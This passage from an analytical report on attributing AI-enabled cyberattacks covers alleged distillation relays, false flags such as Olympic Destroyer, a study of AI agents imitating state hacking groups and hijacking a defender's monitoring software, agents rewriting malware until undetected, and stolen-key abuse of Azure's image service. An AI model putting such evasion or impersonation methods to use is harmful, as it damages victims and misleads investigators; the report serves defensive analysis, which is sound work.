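The relay can mislead an investigator about who wrote a request. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from a network of cameras in Chengdu. If this request travelled through the same pool, its network address would probably have suggested Singapore or Japan, and the account would have belonged to a proxy service working for Moonshot. Only the content would have pointed to the user. An investigator who relied on the address or the account could wrongly attribute the surveillance to somebody in Singapore or to Moonshot.

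Testing one route into a service reveals little about which models answer requests sent through other routes. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from certain coding tools, and relayed requests from some of those users to Claude. If so, a tester using DeepSeek's ordinary chat page could have found only DeepSeek's model, while a programmer using the service through a coding tool received answers from Claude.

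These relays also make a model's name in malware weaker evidence of which model was used. An API address in the code shows where the request went first, but the company at that address may have passed it on. This is unlikely when the company serves its own model, as with HONESTCUE and Gemini, and more likely when it is a reseller. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, even the address of a developer's own service doesn't always show which model answered.

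How often this relaying would mislead an investigator depends on how many requests Kimi handled in those ten days, a total that Moonshot has but Anthropic doesn't give. If Kimi handled 30 million, Moonshot relayed about 1% of them, and an investigator with a single Kimi answer could normally assume that Kimi wrote it. If Kimi handled one million, Moonshot relayed about 30% of them.

Anthropic says that Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. The alleged campaign therefore involved no relay to customers, and the times in Anthropic's records would show when Xiaomi replayed the conversations. Investigators couldn't use those times to work out when the original users were awake.

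### How well other evidence supports the accusations

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the case for the relays rests almost entirely on Anthropic's own records. The distillation claim has more outside support. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. Mitchell reports that Google now regularly detects coordinated distillation campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts, whose operators hide behind proxies and stolen credentials. These reports make the practice Anthropic describes more plausible, but they don't show which companies were responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report described such attempts by researchers and private companies worldwide.

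On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese developers and accused them of systematic distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

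| Company | Named by the US agencies | Named by Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes |
| StepFun | Yes | No |
| SenseTime, Xiaomi | No | Yes |

The lists overlap heavily, but the differences suggest that the agencies didn't simply copy Anthropic's list. The agencies may still have relied on American AI companies for much of their evidence, in which case the two documents are only partly independent.

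An earlier official accusation fits Anthropic's account less well. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot using Opus, a different class of model. The only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Zhipu, which it says gave up. Anthropic may have left something out, but its published findings don't support Kratsios's specific claim.

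Chinese officials have rejected the distillation charges. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that, after Kratsios's accusation, China insisted its AI industry had progressed independently. Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry answered the three agencies on 9 September by crediting the country's self-reliance and openness to cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' charges groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Both ministries responded before Anthropic published its report, so neither was addressing the report's new claims about relays.

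Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, because lawyers would probably advise an innocent company to say little too.

Dishonest routing services could also explain some of the relayed requests. Routing services offer many companies' models through one interface, and Anthropic says that many of the exchanges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed into Claude came from users of independent ones. A dishonest router could sell access to Moonshot's Kimi but send the requests directly to Claude. Claude usually costs more, so this would normally lose money unless the router used stolen keys. Anthropic says the answers ended up in Moonshot's training data, which would be strong evidence against this explanation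 if outsiders could check it.

The best chance of independent evidence may be an investigation in China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the country's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator summoned all seven accused developers but soon focused on these two (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). By 22 September, it hadn't decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

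A regulator would want to investigate a leak of military and police data even if it doubted the story, so the investigation doesn't confirm the relays. But the regulator can question staff and demand the companies' own logs, which would show the other end of any relay. A finding based on those logs would be much stronger corroboration than another American statement. Until then, it is reasonable to accept that large-scale distillation took place and to treat the relays as a plausible allegation from one source that is well placed but has a stake in the matter.

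### What each match would wrongly suggest

Purchased transcripts also make attribution harder. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' chats. Those customers may never have heard of SenseTime. According to Anthropic, SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of the requests in Anthropic's records did come from SenseTime. Training on purchased transcripts can also make one model's answers resemble another's, which complicates any fingerprint test.

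The table sets out the mistaken conclusion that an investigator might draw from each kind of match.

| Arrangement | Network address match | Account match | Output fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The organisation whose network the thief is using carried out the attack | The key's lawful owner ran the campaign | The attacker is a customer of the model's provider |
| Pooled accounts | Everyone behind the proxy's address works together | All the pool's customers are one operator | One operator who uses several models through the pool is several operators |
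| Relay | The customer is in the country where the proxy's traffic comes out | The company that relayed the request also wrote it | The customer chose the model that answered, or the advertised model doesn't exist |
| Purchased transcripts | The intermediary that recorded the chats trained the new model | The people who wrote the prompts were working for the buyer | The buyer's service is relaying requests to the original model |

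## False flags and copied tradecraft

A thief who uses a stolen API key makes the key's owner look guilty, usually without meaning to. Other attackers deliberately try to make investigators blame somebody else. An investigator who matches an AI-enabled attack to a known group could be wrong for any of three reasons:

- The attacker planted a false trace, such as Russian comments in a program that no Russian wrote.
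- The attacker imitated the group by copying its methods.
- The attacker and the group have no connection, but look alike because both use the same model or the same agent framework, the software that lets a model run tools and work through a long task.

Only the planted trace and the imitation are false flags, because nobody who shares a model is trying to deceive anyone. The checks also differ. A planted trace may contradict the rest of the file that contains it, and an imitation will probably go no further than what the imitator could read about the group. But if one model carried out two attacks for two strangers, every trace may be genuine. An analyst can discount the resemblance only by finding out what the model does for everyone else. (Forged model fingerprints and watermarks would mislead an investigator about the tool, which is a separate problem.)

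False flags are older than generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a research institute, describes several kinds. A state can invent a hacktivist group online to claim responsibility for an attack, make the activity appear to come from the party it wants to frame, or use malware that analysts already associate with someone else.

### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

On 9 February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people couldn't print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi.

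Talos, the research group of the networking company Cisco, found similarities in the malware that pointed to several known groups. It wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a program from the North Korean group Lazarus did. It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool from the Chinese group APT3, and it created encryption keys with a function that only APT10, another Chinese group, was known to have used. It also spread in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017.

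Most of these clues were weak. Public reports had already described the Lazarus wiping method, so anyone could have copied it. APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, a free program, which could explain the shared code. Talos had no such explanation for the APT10 function but concluded that the software alone could not identify the attacker.

The most convincing clue was the Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's programming tools insert into the programs they build. It records which tools made which parts. Olympic Destroyer's header exactly matched the one in known Lazarus malware, and SecurityWeek reports that it appeared in no other file in the security company Kaspersky's database.

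The likelihood ratio for a match this rare has to allow for forgery as well as coincidence. Suppose that Lazarus would always leave this header, that an unrelated program would have it by chance one time in a million, and that one in 50 other attackers would copy it to frame Lazarus. If Lazarus is innocent, the probability of a match is about 2%, almost all of it from forgery, so the likelihood ratio is about 50 instead of a million. Even for a rarer trait, the ratio can't rise above 50 unless the analyst can rule out forgery.

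Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains that its researchers took a second look at the file because the attackers' motives and some of their methods at an affected site in South Korea didn't fit Lazarus. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the file's header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that tool came out, and it started with code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

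Kaspersky also found a version of the malware with a genuine header, which somebody had uploaded to a scanning service from France on the day of the attack. This version's timestamp was less than two hours after the attack began. Kaspersky thinks the attackers made it in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers apparently expected someone to find the match and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove. They copied the header perfectly, but they would have had to change much of the program to match it.

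Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the real attacker. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against six members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). The UK government also blamed the GRU and said that its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese (*UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). The charges are accusations, and the American announcement describes what each officer allegedly did but doesn't give the evidence. Talos had warned in 2018 that organisations with intelligence sources might be the least willing to share what they knew.

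### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a hacking group probably based in Russia, used two programs, Neuron and Nautilus, that were very likely Iranian. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned about them in 2017 and 2018 after finding them on victims' computers alongside Turla's own malware. It reported their origin in *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency. The people behind the programs almost certainly didn't know that Turla was using them.

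Several pieces of evidence supported this conclusion:

- On some computers, an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the program, and Turla's servers had connected to it later.
- Turla had scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for an Iranian backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Whoever had installed the backdoors would presumably have known where they were.
- Turla had broken into the Iranian group's own servers. It had copied files and recordings of what the operators typed, and had gained access to passwords, lists of victims and the code needed to build the tools.

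The break-in also explains how Turla could control the programs, which accepted commands only from someone with the right cryptographic keys. A private key is normally strong evidence of who is in control, but here two groups had the same keys because Turla had stolen them from the other.

An analyst with evidence from only one infected computer might have found Iranian malware and blamed Iran, or seen a Turla server and assumed Turla had written the malware. NCSC and its partners could see the order of events across many victims. NCSC says Turla was pursuing its own intelligence needs, and doesn't claim that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. The takeover may therefore not have been a false flag, although it could mislead investigators as badly as one.

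### Five state groups played by one model

The Olympic Destroyer attackers copied details of one program, but copying a group's whole way of working used to require a skilled team. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) investigated whether an AI agent could do this from a written description. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and usually state-backed group of hackers.

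The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of five hacking groups, based on their public pages in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Three of the groups are Russian: APT28, APT29 (also known as Midnight Blizzard) and APT44, the GRU unit charged over Olympic Destroyer. The other two are Lazarus, the group the Olympic attackers had framed, and China's APT41.

Each agent attacked two test networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on two organisations in a military intelligence exercise. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack, and each session lasted about six hours. The five profiles, two networks and two defender models made 20 runs.

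The paper counted all ten runs on the company network as compromises, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. The split is slightly less clean than those counts suggest. One of the ten compromises involved only two machines, although the paper defines a compromise as control of the whole domain or at least three machines. On the military network, an agent that took two machines after the defender's session had ended was counted as a failure. Still, the design of the network clearly mattered more than which group the agent was playing.

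The researchers then checked how many of the techniques they had observed on the company network also appeared in the assigned group's public profile.

| Profile given to the agent | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The agents also resembled each other. Balassone and colleagues report that all 20 runs opened with the same three techniques: scanning the network, looking for its services and guessing passwords. (Their list for one military run omits the scanning, so that run may be an exception.) In eight of the ten company runs, the agent took over the defender's security-monitoring program and used it to control other machines, a behaviour that appears in no group's profile.

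Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now act like known state groups. This undermines attribution based on attackers' working habits (TTPs), and they call it a "collapse" in their subtitle.

### Has attribution by TTPs collapsed?

The percentages in the table don't show that an analyst would have blamed the wrong group. ATT&CK profiles are broad, and each of the five groups has at least 30 to 50 techniques that were possible on these networks. Suppose an agent playing one group uses 42 techniques, of which 30 are in that group's profile and 28 are in another's. It matches the first profile at 71% and the second at 67%, which hardly helps to choose between the two groups. To test whether the agents could pass for particular groups, the researchers would have had to compare each run with all five profiles, but they report only the match with the assigned one.

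Some of their other results suggest that the runs would have been hard to tell apart. They describe three techniques as each specific to one group's agents: reusing stolen password hashes (APT28), copying the network's central password store in a certain way (APT29), and intercepting passwords at login (APT41). But agents playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus also reused stolen hashes, an agent playing APT44 copied the password store in the same way, and one playing APT28 intercepted passwords.

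This strengthens the argument about convergence but weakens the one about impersonation, because someone who wants to frame APT28 has to look more like APT28 than like APT29. Balassone and colleagues partly accept this. The runs reproduced only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in the assigned profiles, and they write that defenders can't distinguish the groups "not because the emulation is too good, but because it is too generic". That is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the agents could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups.

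The scoring was also somewhat circular. The researchers took the agents' instructions from the same ATT&CK pages they later used to score the results. The model that carried out the attacks also drafted each list of techniques, which a person then checked. No run used an agent without a profile. If such an agent had matched APT28's profile at 65%, the instructions to imitate APT28 would have added very little.

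The test network could explain much of the convergence. Its monitoring program had preset passwords, which a human team with no AI might well have exploited too. The researchers also expected all five groups to use the three opening techniques, so even perfect imitations would have started alike. Every attacker ran on the same model, and agents based on different models might behave less alike. Every main run also used the same agent framework. A preliminary test with a different framework gave similar match rates for APT28 and APT29, but that framework came from two of the paper's co-authors.

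No analyst tried to identify the groups without knowing the answers. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a benchmark with a more suitable task, in which the solver picks the most plausible actor from several candidates. A good experiment would give analysts a mix of records from genuine intrusions, agents with profiles and agents without them, and let them answer "none of these". With five groups to choose from, guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Impersonation would be a serious problem if analysts usually blamed the group an agent was playing, but if they did no better than guessing, the problem would be convergence.

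The agents also left out some behaviours that make real groups recognisable. None gained entry by phishing, although one tried. None used custom malware, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled or removed its traces. An analyst who expected APT29, known for staying hidden for long periods, should have been suspicious of an intruder that guessed passwords so noisily. A laboratory run also has no history, payments or choice of victims, so it can't test attribution that combines all of these.

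Seven of the paper's eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agent framework and one of the two defender models. The paper declares no competing interests, but a company that sells such systems benefits when they look formidable. This gives more reason to doubt the word "collapse" than to doubt the counts.

A list of ATT&CK techniques, especially from the early stages of an intrusion, is probably poor evidence of who directed an AI agent. Such lists were never very strong evidence, because groups already shared hacking tools. The experiment doesn't show that analysts would have named the wrong group.

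### Skill as a failing clue

Analysts used to treat a skilled, sustained campaign against many victims as a sign of a state or a large criminal group, because few others had the staff to run one. Anthropic has warned that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, and that warning applies here. The method behind GTG-1002's AI-run campaign has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates. Free agent frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling.

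Suppose a state's campaign was once 20 times as likely as a criminal's to show skill, and is now only twice as likely. If the two were equally likely suspects beforehand, evidence of skill used to raise the probability of a state to 95% and now raises it to 67%. These figures are invented, but they show how an analyst who relies on the old ratio could become nearly certain from a weak clue.

File traces are also becoming less durable. GTG-20006, which Anthropic cautiously links to Midnight Blizzard, had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. An analyst who relied on file hashes would soon lose track of the group. Anthropic could still use its account records, which a victim would not have.

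### GREYVIBE

The Finnish security company WithSecure reached a partial attribution without that advantage. It tracks a group it calls GREYVIBE, which has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials, businesses and civilians since at least August 2025. The group sent emails posing as Ukrainian institutions and set up fake websites for adult clubs, some of which infected the phones of Ukrainian combatants with spyware.

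GREYVIBE appears to have used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram at almost every stage, from making pictures for the fake clubs to writing malware and the commands the group ran on victims' computers. WithSecure still rates the group's skill as only low to moderate. It thinks the group probably wrote one of its malware programs, LegionRelay, with AI help. Design flaws in LegionRelay let the researchers observe the group's activity for an extended period.

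WithSecure found comments and control panels in Russian, computers with Russian settings and Moscow time, and operators who communicated in Russian and translated between Russian and Ukrainian. Over several months, the operators' activity on victims' computers also matched Moscow working hours. In its announcement, the company expressed high confidence that the operators speak Russian and work in the Moscow time zone.

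Some of these clues are easier to fake than others. Anyone can write comments in Russian or change a computer's clock. GREYVIBE itself made a fake Russian login screen, which WithSecure thinks was probably meant to convince Ukrainian soldiers that they had gained access to a Russian military system. A single Russian-language file would therefore have been weak evidence. The working hours would have been harder to fake because the operators would have had to keep to them for months, but they don't point only to Russia, since Turkey and Kenya share Moscow's time, as does Ukraine in summer.

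WithSecure has high confidence that the campaign serves Russian state interests, because the group mainly attacked Ukrainians and sought intelligence about the war. To fake this pattern, another group would have had to spend months spying on people of little use to its own side. The targeting still doesn't establish who directed the work, and WithSecure can't say whether the group belongs to the state, takes instructions from it or combines state employees with criminals.

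GREYVIBE's links to older activity were the least certain part of the attribution. Early samples seem to have been made with a builder, a program for packaging malware, that may be connected to the Russian-speaking criminal group TrickBot. That would suggest a link to UAC-0098, a cluster that probably includes former TrickBot members and had previously attacked Ukraine. WithSecure has only low-to-moderate confidence that current or former criminals are involved, and thinks GREYVIBE is unlikely to be just UAC-0098 under a new name. It has found no definite link to any group analysts already tracked.

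A shared tool can mislead analysts about who runs a campaign. WithSecure first thought that only GREYVIBE used a program called PhantomRelay, then found it in several apparently unrelated criminal campaigns. It now separates the basic version, whose origin it doesn't know, from two versions that GREYVIBE developed. An analyst who attributed every copy of PhantomRelay to GREYVIBE would have mistaken ordinary fraudsters for the group's spies.

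WithSecure suggests that GREYVIBE may use AI partly to avoid reusing old code that could connect it to its past. The group's weak links to earlier groups are consistent with this, but a new group would also have weak links.

### What each clue costs to fake

Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* recommends that analysts expect deception and give more weight to signals that persist across campaigns. The cases above suggest a rough ranking of signals by what a forger would have to do to fake them.

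| Clue | Cost of faking it | What the forger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language of comments, slang and aliases | Very low | Type them, or ask a model to |
| Clock and language settings | Very low | Change them on each machine |
| Techniques and code described in public reports | Low | Read the reports, or give them to an agent |
| Apparent skill | Low and falling | Use a strong model with a free agent framework |
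| Details of how a program was built | Low to copy, high to make consistent | Make the rest of the program agree with them |
| Working hours over several months | Moderate | Keep to another country's day without lapses |
| Unpublished malware and private keys | High | Steal them from their owner, as Turla did |
| Choice of victims over a long campaign | High | Spend months on targets that suit someone else |
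| Where a service's income goes | Very high | Give the money to the person being framed |

AI mostly makes it easier to fake the clues that were already easy to fake. In the Burke Institute case, the operators told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, and a forger could just as easily ask a model to add such signs. AI may also make working hours less useful as evidence of who the operators are, because an agent can run at any time of day. The hours when a person gives the agent instructions would be better evidence, but a victim may see only what the agent does.

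A clue that is hard to fake may still fit many people, as activity during Moscow office hours does. An analyst therefore has to consider both how many innocent parties would leave the same trace and how hard it would be to plant. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's aims. A spy can afford to send one small payment to a rival's account, but someone who runs a criminal service for profit can't send all of its income there.

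The prosecutor investigating the three undressing sites has another reason to give little weight to the gems, the animation and the misspelling, because a competitor who wanted to frame the owner of one site could copy them in an afternoon. If she found that customers of all three sites had paid into that owner's account for a year, a competitor could have framed him only by giving him a year's revenue.

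## Two attributions that reached courts and regulators

A company that wants a court to seize a website, or a regulator that wants to impose a fine, must make at least some of its evidence public. Two American cases show how much such evidence can establish. In one, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, which resold stolen access to AI models. Customers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. In the other, state and federal investigators looked for whoever had sent New Hampshire voters a phone message in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice.

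### Stolen keys and shared software

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know how they had obtained every key.

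Microsoft knew the upstream model from the start because the requests reached its own servers. Azure normally keeps prompts and images for up to 30 days, but files them under the customer whose key came with the request. These records therefore pointed to the companies that had lost their keys, and Microsoft needed other evidence to find the people using those keys.

The network relied on two programs. One, called de3u, gave users a simple page for requesting pictures. The other was a proxy that forwarded the requests to Azure with stolen keys, saved the pictures on an Amazon server in Virginia and sent them back to users. The code for both was in online repositories, where two of the account names, "notfiz" and "cg-dot", resembled aliases that people in the network used.

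Proxy code is weak evidence of who runs a particular service, even though the account name on its repository is good evidence of who maintains the code. Microsoft alleges that three of the defendants had their own versions of the proxy. One version worked with Google's cloud service and apparently stolen Google keys. Two services that used the proxy could therefore have had different operators and different upstream models.

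The pictures arrived with C2PA metadata that named Microsoft's service as their source. The network's software could replace this record with de3u's own metadata. An investigator who found an altered picture online could then link it to de3u through its metadata, but not to the model or to the de3u user who had made it.

### The seized website and the reaction to it

Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says that the complaint was sealed until January. By then, a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

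Microsoft also used the network's web addresses to argue that a Virginia court could hear a case against people in other countries. The network had one address ending in .org and one ending in .net, and the organisations that manage all such addresses are based in Reston, Virginia. An address ending in .org can give a court some power over the site even though it reveals almost nothing about the owner.

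The lawsuit also produced new evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that people in the group's online channels began to guess who the John Does were. One post claimed that "Fiz" had accidentally revealed his first name, Arian, on two coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

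Some people wrote to the lawyers to blame others. On 11 January 2025, the day after Law360 reported on the unsealed filings, someone emailed them to say they should look for "drago", who was supposedly using and selling Azure access. Another message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and listed "asakuri" among the people involved. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes the sender of that message, who insisted that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything".

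These messages are useful leads but weak proof, because rivals or defendants trying to shift the blame may have written them. The LinkedIn profile had no posts or followers, so it could have been fake or belonged to an unrelated man called Arian. The claim about the coding sites is more useful because an investigator could check it against the sites' records.

### From ten unnamed defendants to four names

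On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed a proposed new complaint that named four people.

| Name in the complaint | Alias | Where Microsoft believes he lives | What Microsoft alleges he had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | Control of de3u's website and code, and of stolen keys |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | Access to a version of the proxy for Google's cloud |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Access to proxy domains, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy |
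| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Control of proxy domains, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy |

Microsoft identifies Yadegarnia as Doe 1 of its original ten John Does but doesn't match the other three men it named to any of the ten. Two of those three, Drago and Asakuri, are the people the January messages accused. Microsoft may already have been investigating them, or it may have learned of them through the lawsuit.

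Microsoft says it learned Yadegarnia's identity through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the part of a lawsuit when each side can obtain records from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders such as hosting companies. Microsoft doesn't specify which records connected any of the four aliases to a legal name, so readers of the complaint can't check the most important step in the attribution.

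Microsoft also identified some people without naming them. It dropped its claims against Doe 2, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complicating any criminal case. It did so "without prejudice", so it can sue again. It withheld the name of someone in Florida for a similar reason. Doe 3, who apparently lives in Austria and uses the alias "Sekrit", remained an unnamed defendant.

### Creators, providers and users

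Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into three groups: creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often with different levels of service and payment; and users, the customers who made the pictures. Providers are the closest to what an investigator of undressing sites would call operators.

The boundary between creators and providers is less clear. Microsoft's diagram of the network puts Fiz among the providers, although its complaint alleges that he controlled de3u's source code. The complaint calls both groups "Infrastructure Provider Defendants". But someone could write and publish a proxy without selling stolen access, so proof that a person wrote the code wouldn't establish that he ran a service.

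The remaining John Does, 4 to 10, are users. Microsoft knows four of them only by aliases and accuses them of making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The other three, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained illegal access but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

The division matters because Microsoft's claims include racketeering, which requires it to show that the defendants worked together as an enterprise. Shared software is only modest evidence of that. Microsoft also alleges that at least two defendants were known associates of each other, but it doesn't say which two. The message about the "old guys" contrasted them with "the real enterprise", which suggests two competing groups. Its author may have lied, but Microsoft can't easily rely on the message as a tip about Drago while ignoring what it implies about the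 network's structure.

The other claims depend less on how the defendants were connected. They are computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protections, trespass, interference with customers' contracts and a trademark claim. The trademark claim is based on metadata that named Microsoft as the source of the pictures. The metadata correctly identified the service that made them, but Microsoft argues that it would mislead people into thinking the company had approved them. The link to the model supports this claim even though it doesn't identify a defendant.

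### What the court has decided

The court's known rulings are a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction and permission to seize the website. None of these is a final verdict on Microsoft's claims. The judge approved the seizure while the case was still sealed, so the defendants had no chance to challenge the evidence first.

Law360's page for the case lists no final judgment, and there is no public sign that any defendant has disputed the evidence in court. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign police, but almost two years after the lawsuit began, no criminal charges appear to have followed.

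If the four men never respond, the court may enter a default judgment, ruling for Microsoft because they didn't defend the case. The same court did this in an earlier Microsoft lawsuit against two John Does, granting a default judgment and permanent injunction after nobody objected to a magistrate's recommendation (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021). A similar ruling against Storm-2139 would let Microsoft keep the site out of the defendants' hands, but it would add little evidence that Microsoft had named the right people.

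### Which tool cloned Biden's voice?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice like Biden's told them to save their vote for the November election. Voting in the primary wouldn't have stopped them from voting in November. Investigators used almost entirely separate evidence to identify what had made the voice and who had sent the calls.

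Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, announced an answer to the first question four days after the calls. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, wrote that the company's analysis suggested the audio was made with text-to-speech (TTS) software from ElevenLabs. Biometric Update's *From Joe Biden to Taylor Swift, the era of the celebrity deepfakes* describes a four-stage analysis of the 39-second recording. Pindrop removed noise and silence, cut the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared it with a database of other samples.

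Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS (Text To Speech) system using similar components", according to NBC New York. By including similar systems, Pindrop acknowledged the open-set problem, but it isn't clear whether the 99% accounts for how common ElevenLabs' software was.

Bloomberg News obtained the recording from the state attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' own detection tool, which gave almost the opposite result, a 2% chance that the voice was synthetic or from ElevenLabs. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that other tools recognised the recording as a deepfake but couldn't identify what had made it. Phone calls degrade sound, which might explain why the company's tool failed. When PolitiFact later tried the recording on four detectors, an expert warned it not to rely on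 any such tool.

ElevenLabs' records provided better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings, traced the recording to its creator and suspended the creator's account. The report relies on one unnamed source, but the search usefully tested Pindrop's result because it could have found nothing. In February, a street magician from New Orleans told NBC News that he had made the recording, and NBC reported that he had used ElevenLabs. His account makes it very likely that Pindrop was right and that the 2% result was wrong.

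### Who sent the calls?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, followed the calls backwards. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry a number of them.
2. Lingo said that it had received the calls from a company called Life Corporation.
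3. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a business under the same ownership, had used its equipment to send them.
4. Life's answers also identified Voice Broadcasting's client as Steve Kramer, a political consultant.

Life answered the FCC's subpoena on 7 February, 16 days before NBC published the magician's story. The FCC therefore seems to have had Kramer's name before the public knew who made the recording.

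The number that voters saw on their phones would have led investigators to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer later admitted that he had chosen the number deliberately. The former chair had little reason to tell Biden's supporters to stay at home, and reported the calls to the attorney general's office the next morning. According to the magician, Kramer believed the false number would make the calls untraceable. But Kramer had changed only what voters saw, and each company that handled the calls could still identify who had passed them to it.

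The remaining details came from subpoenas. On the morning of 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to the magician, who sent back two recordings 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of voters, a start time and the false number, and the company made 9,581 calls. After the news broke, Kramer texted the magician "shhhhhhh" with a link to an article. The magician said that Kramer also asked him to delete their emails.

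This evidence is hard to dismiss because several people held matching records. Kramer's own files contained his emails with the magician, Life had his instructions to Voice Broadcasting, and the magician had screenshots of the payments. Life also identified Kramer before he publicly admitted responsibility on 26 February and gave investigators a long interview three days later. The order matters because Kramer had something to gain from taking credit. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

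There is less evidence about whether anyone sponsored Kramer. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, but Kramer and the Phillips campaign both denied that the campaign was involved. The FCC doesn't claim to have found a sponsor.

### A large fine and an acquittal

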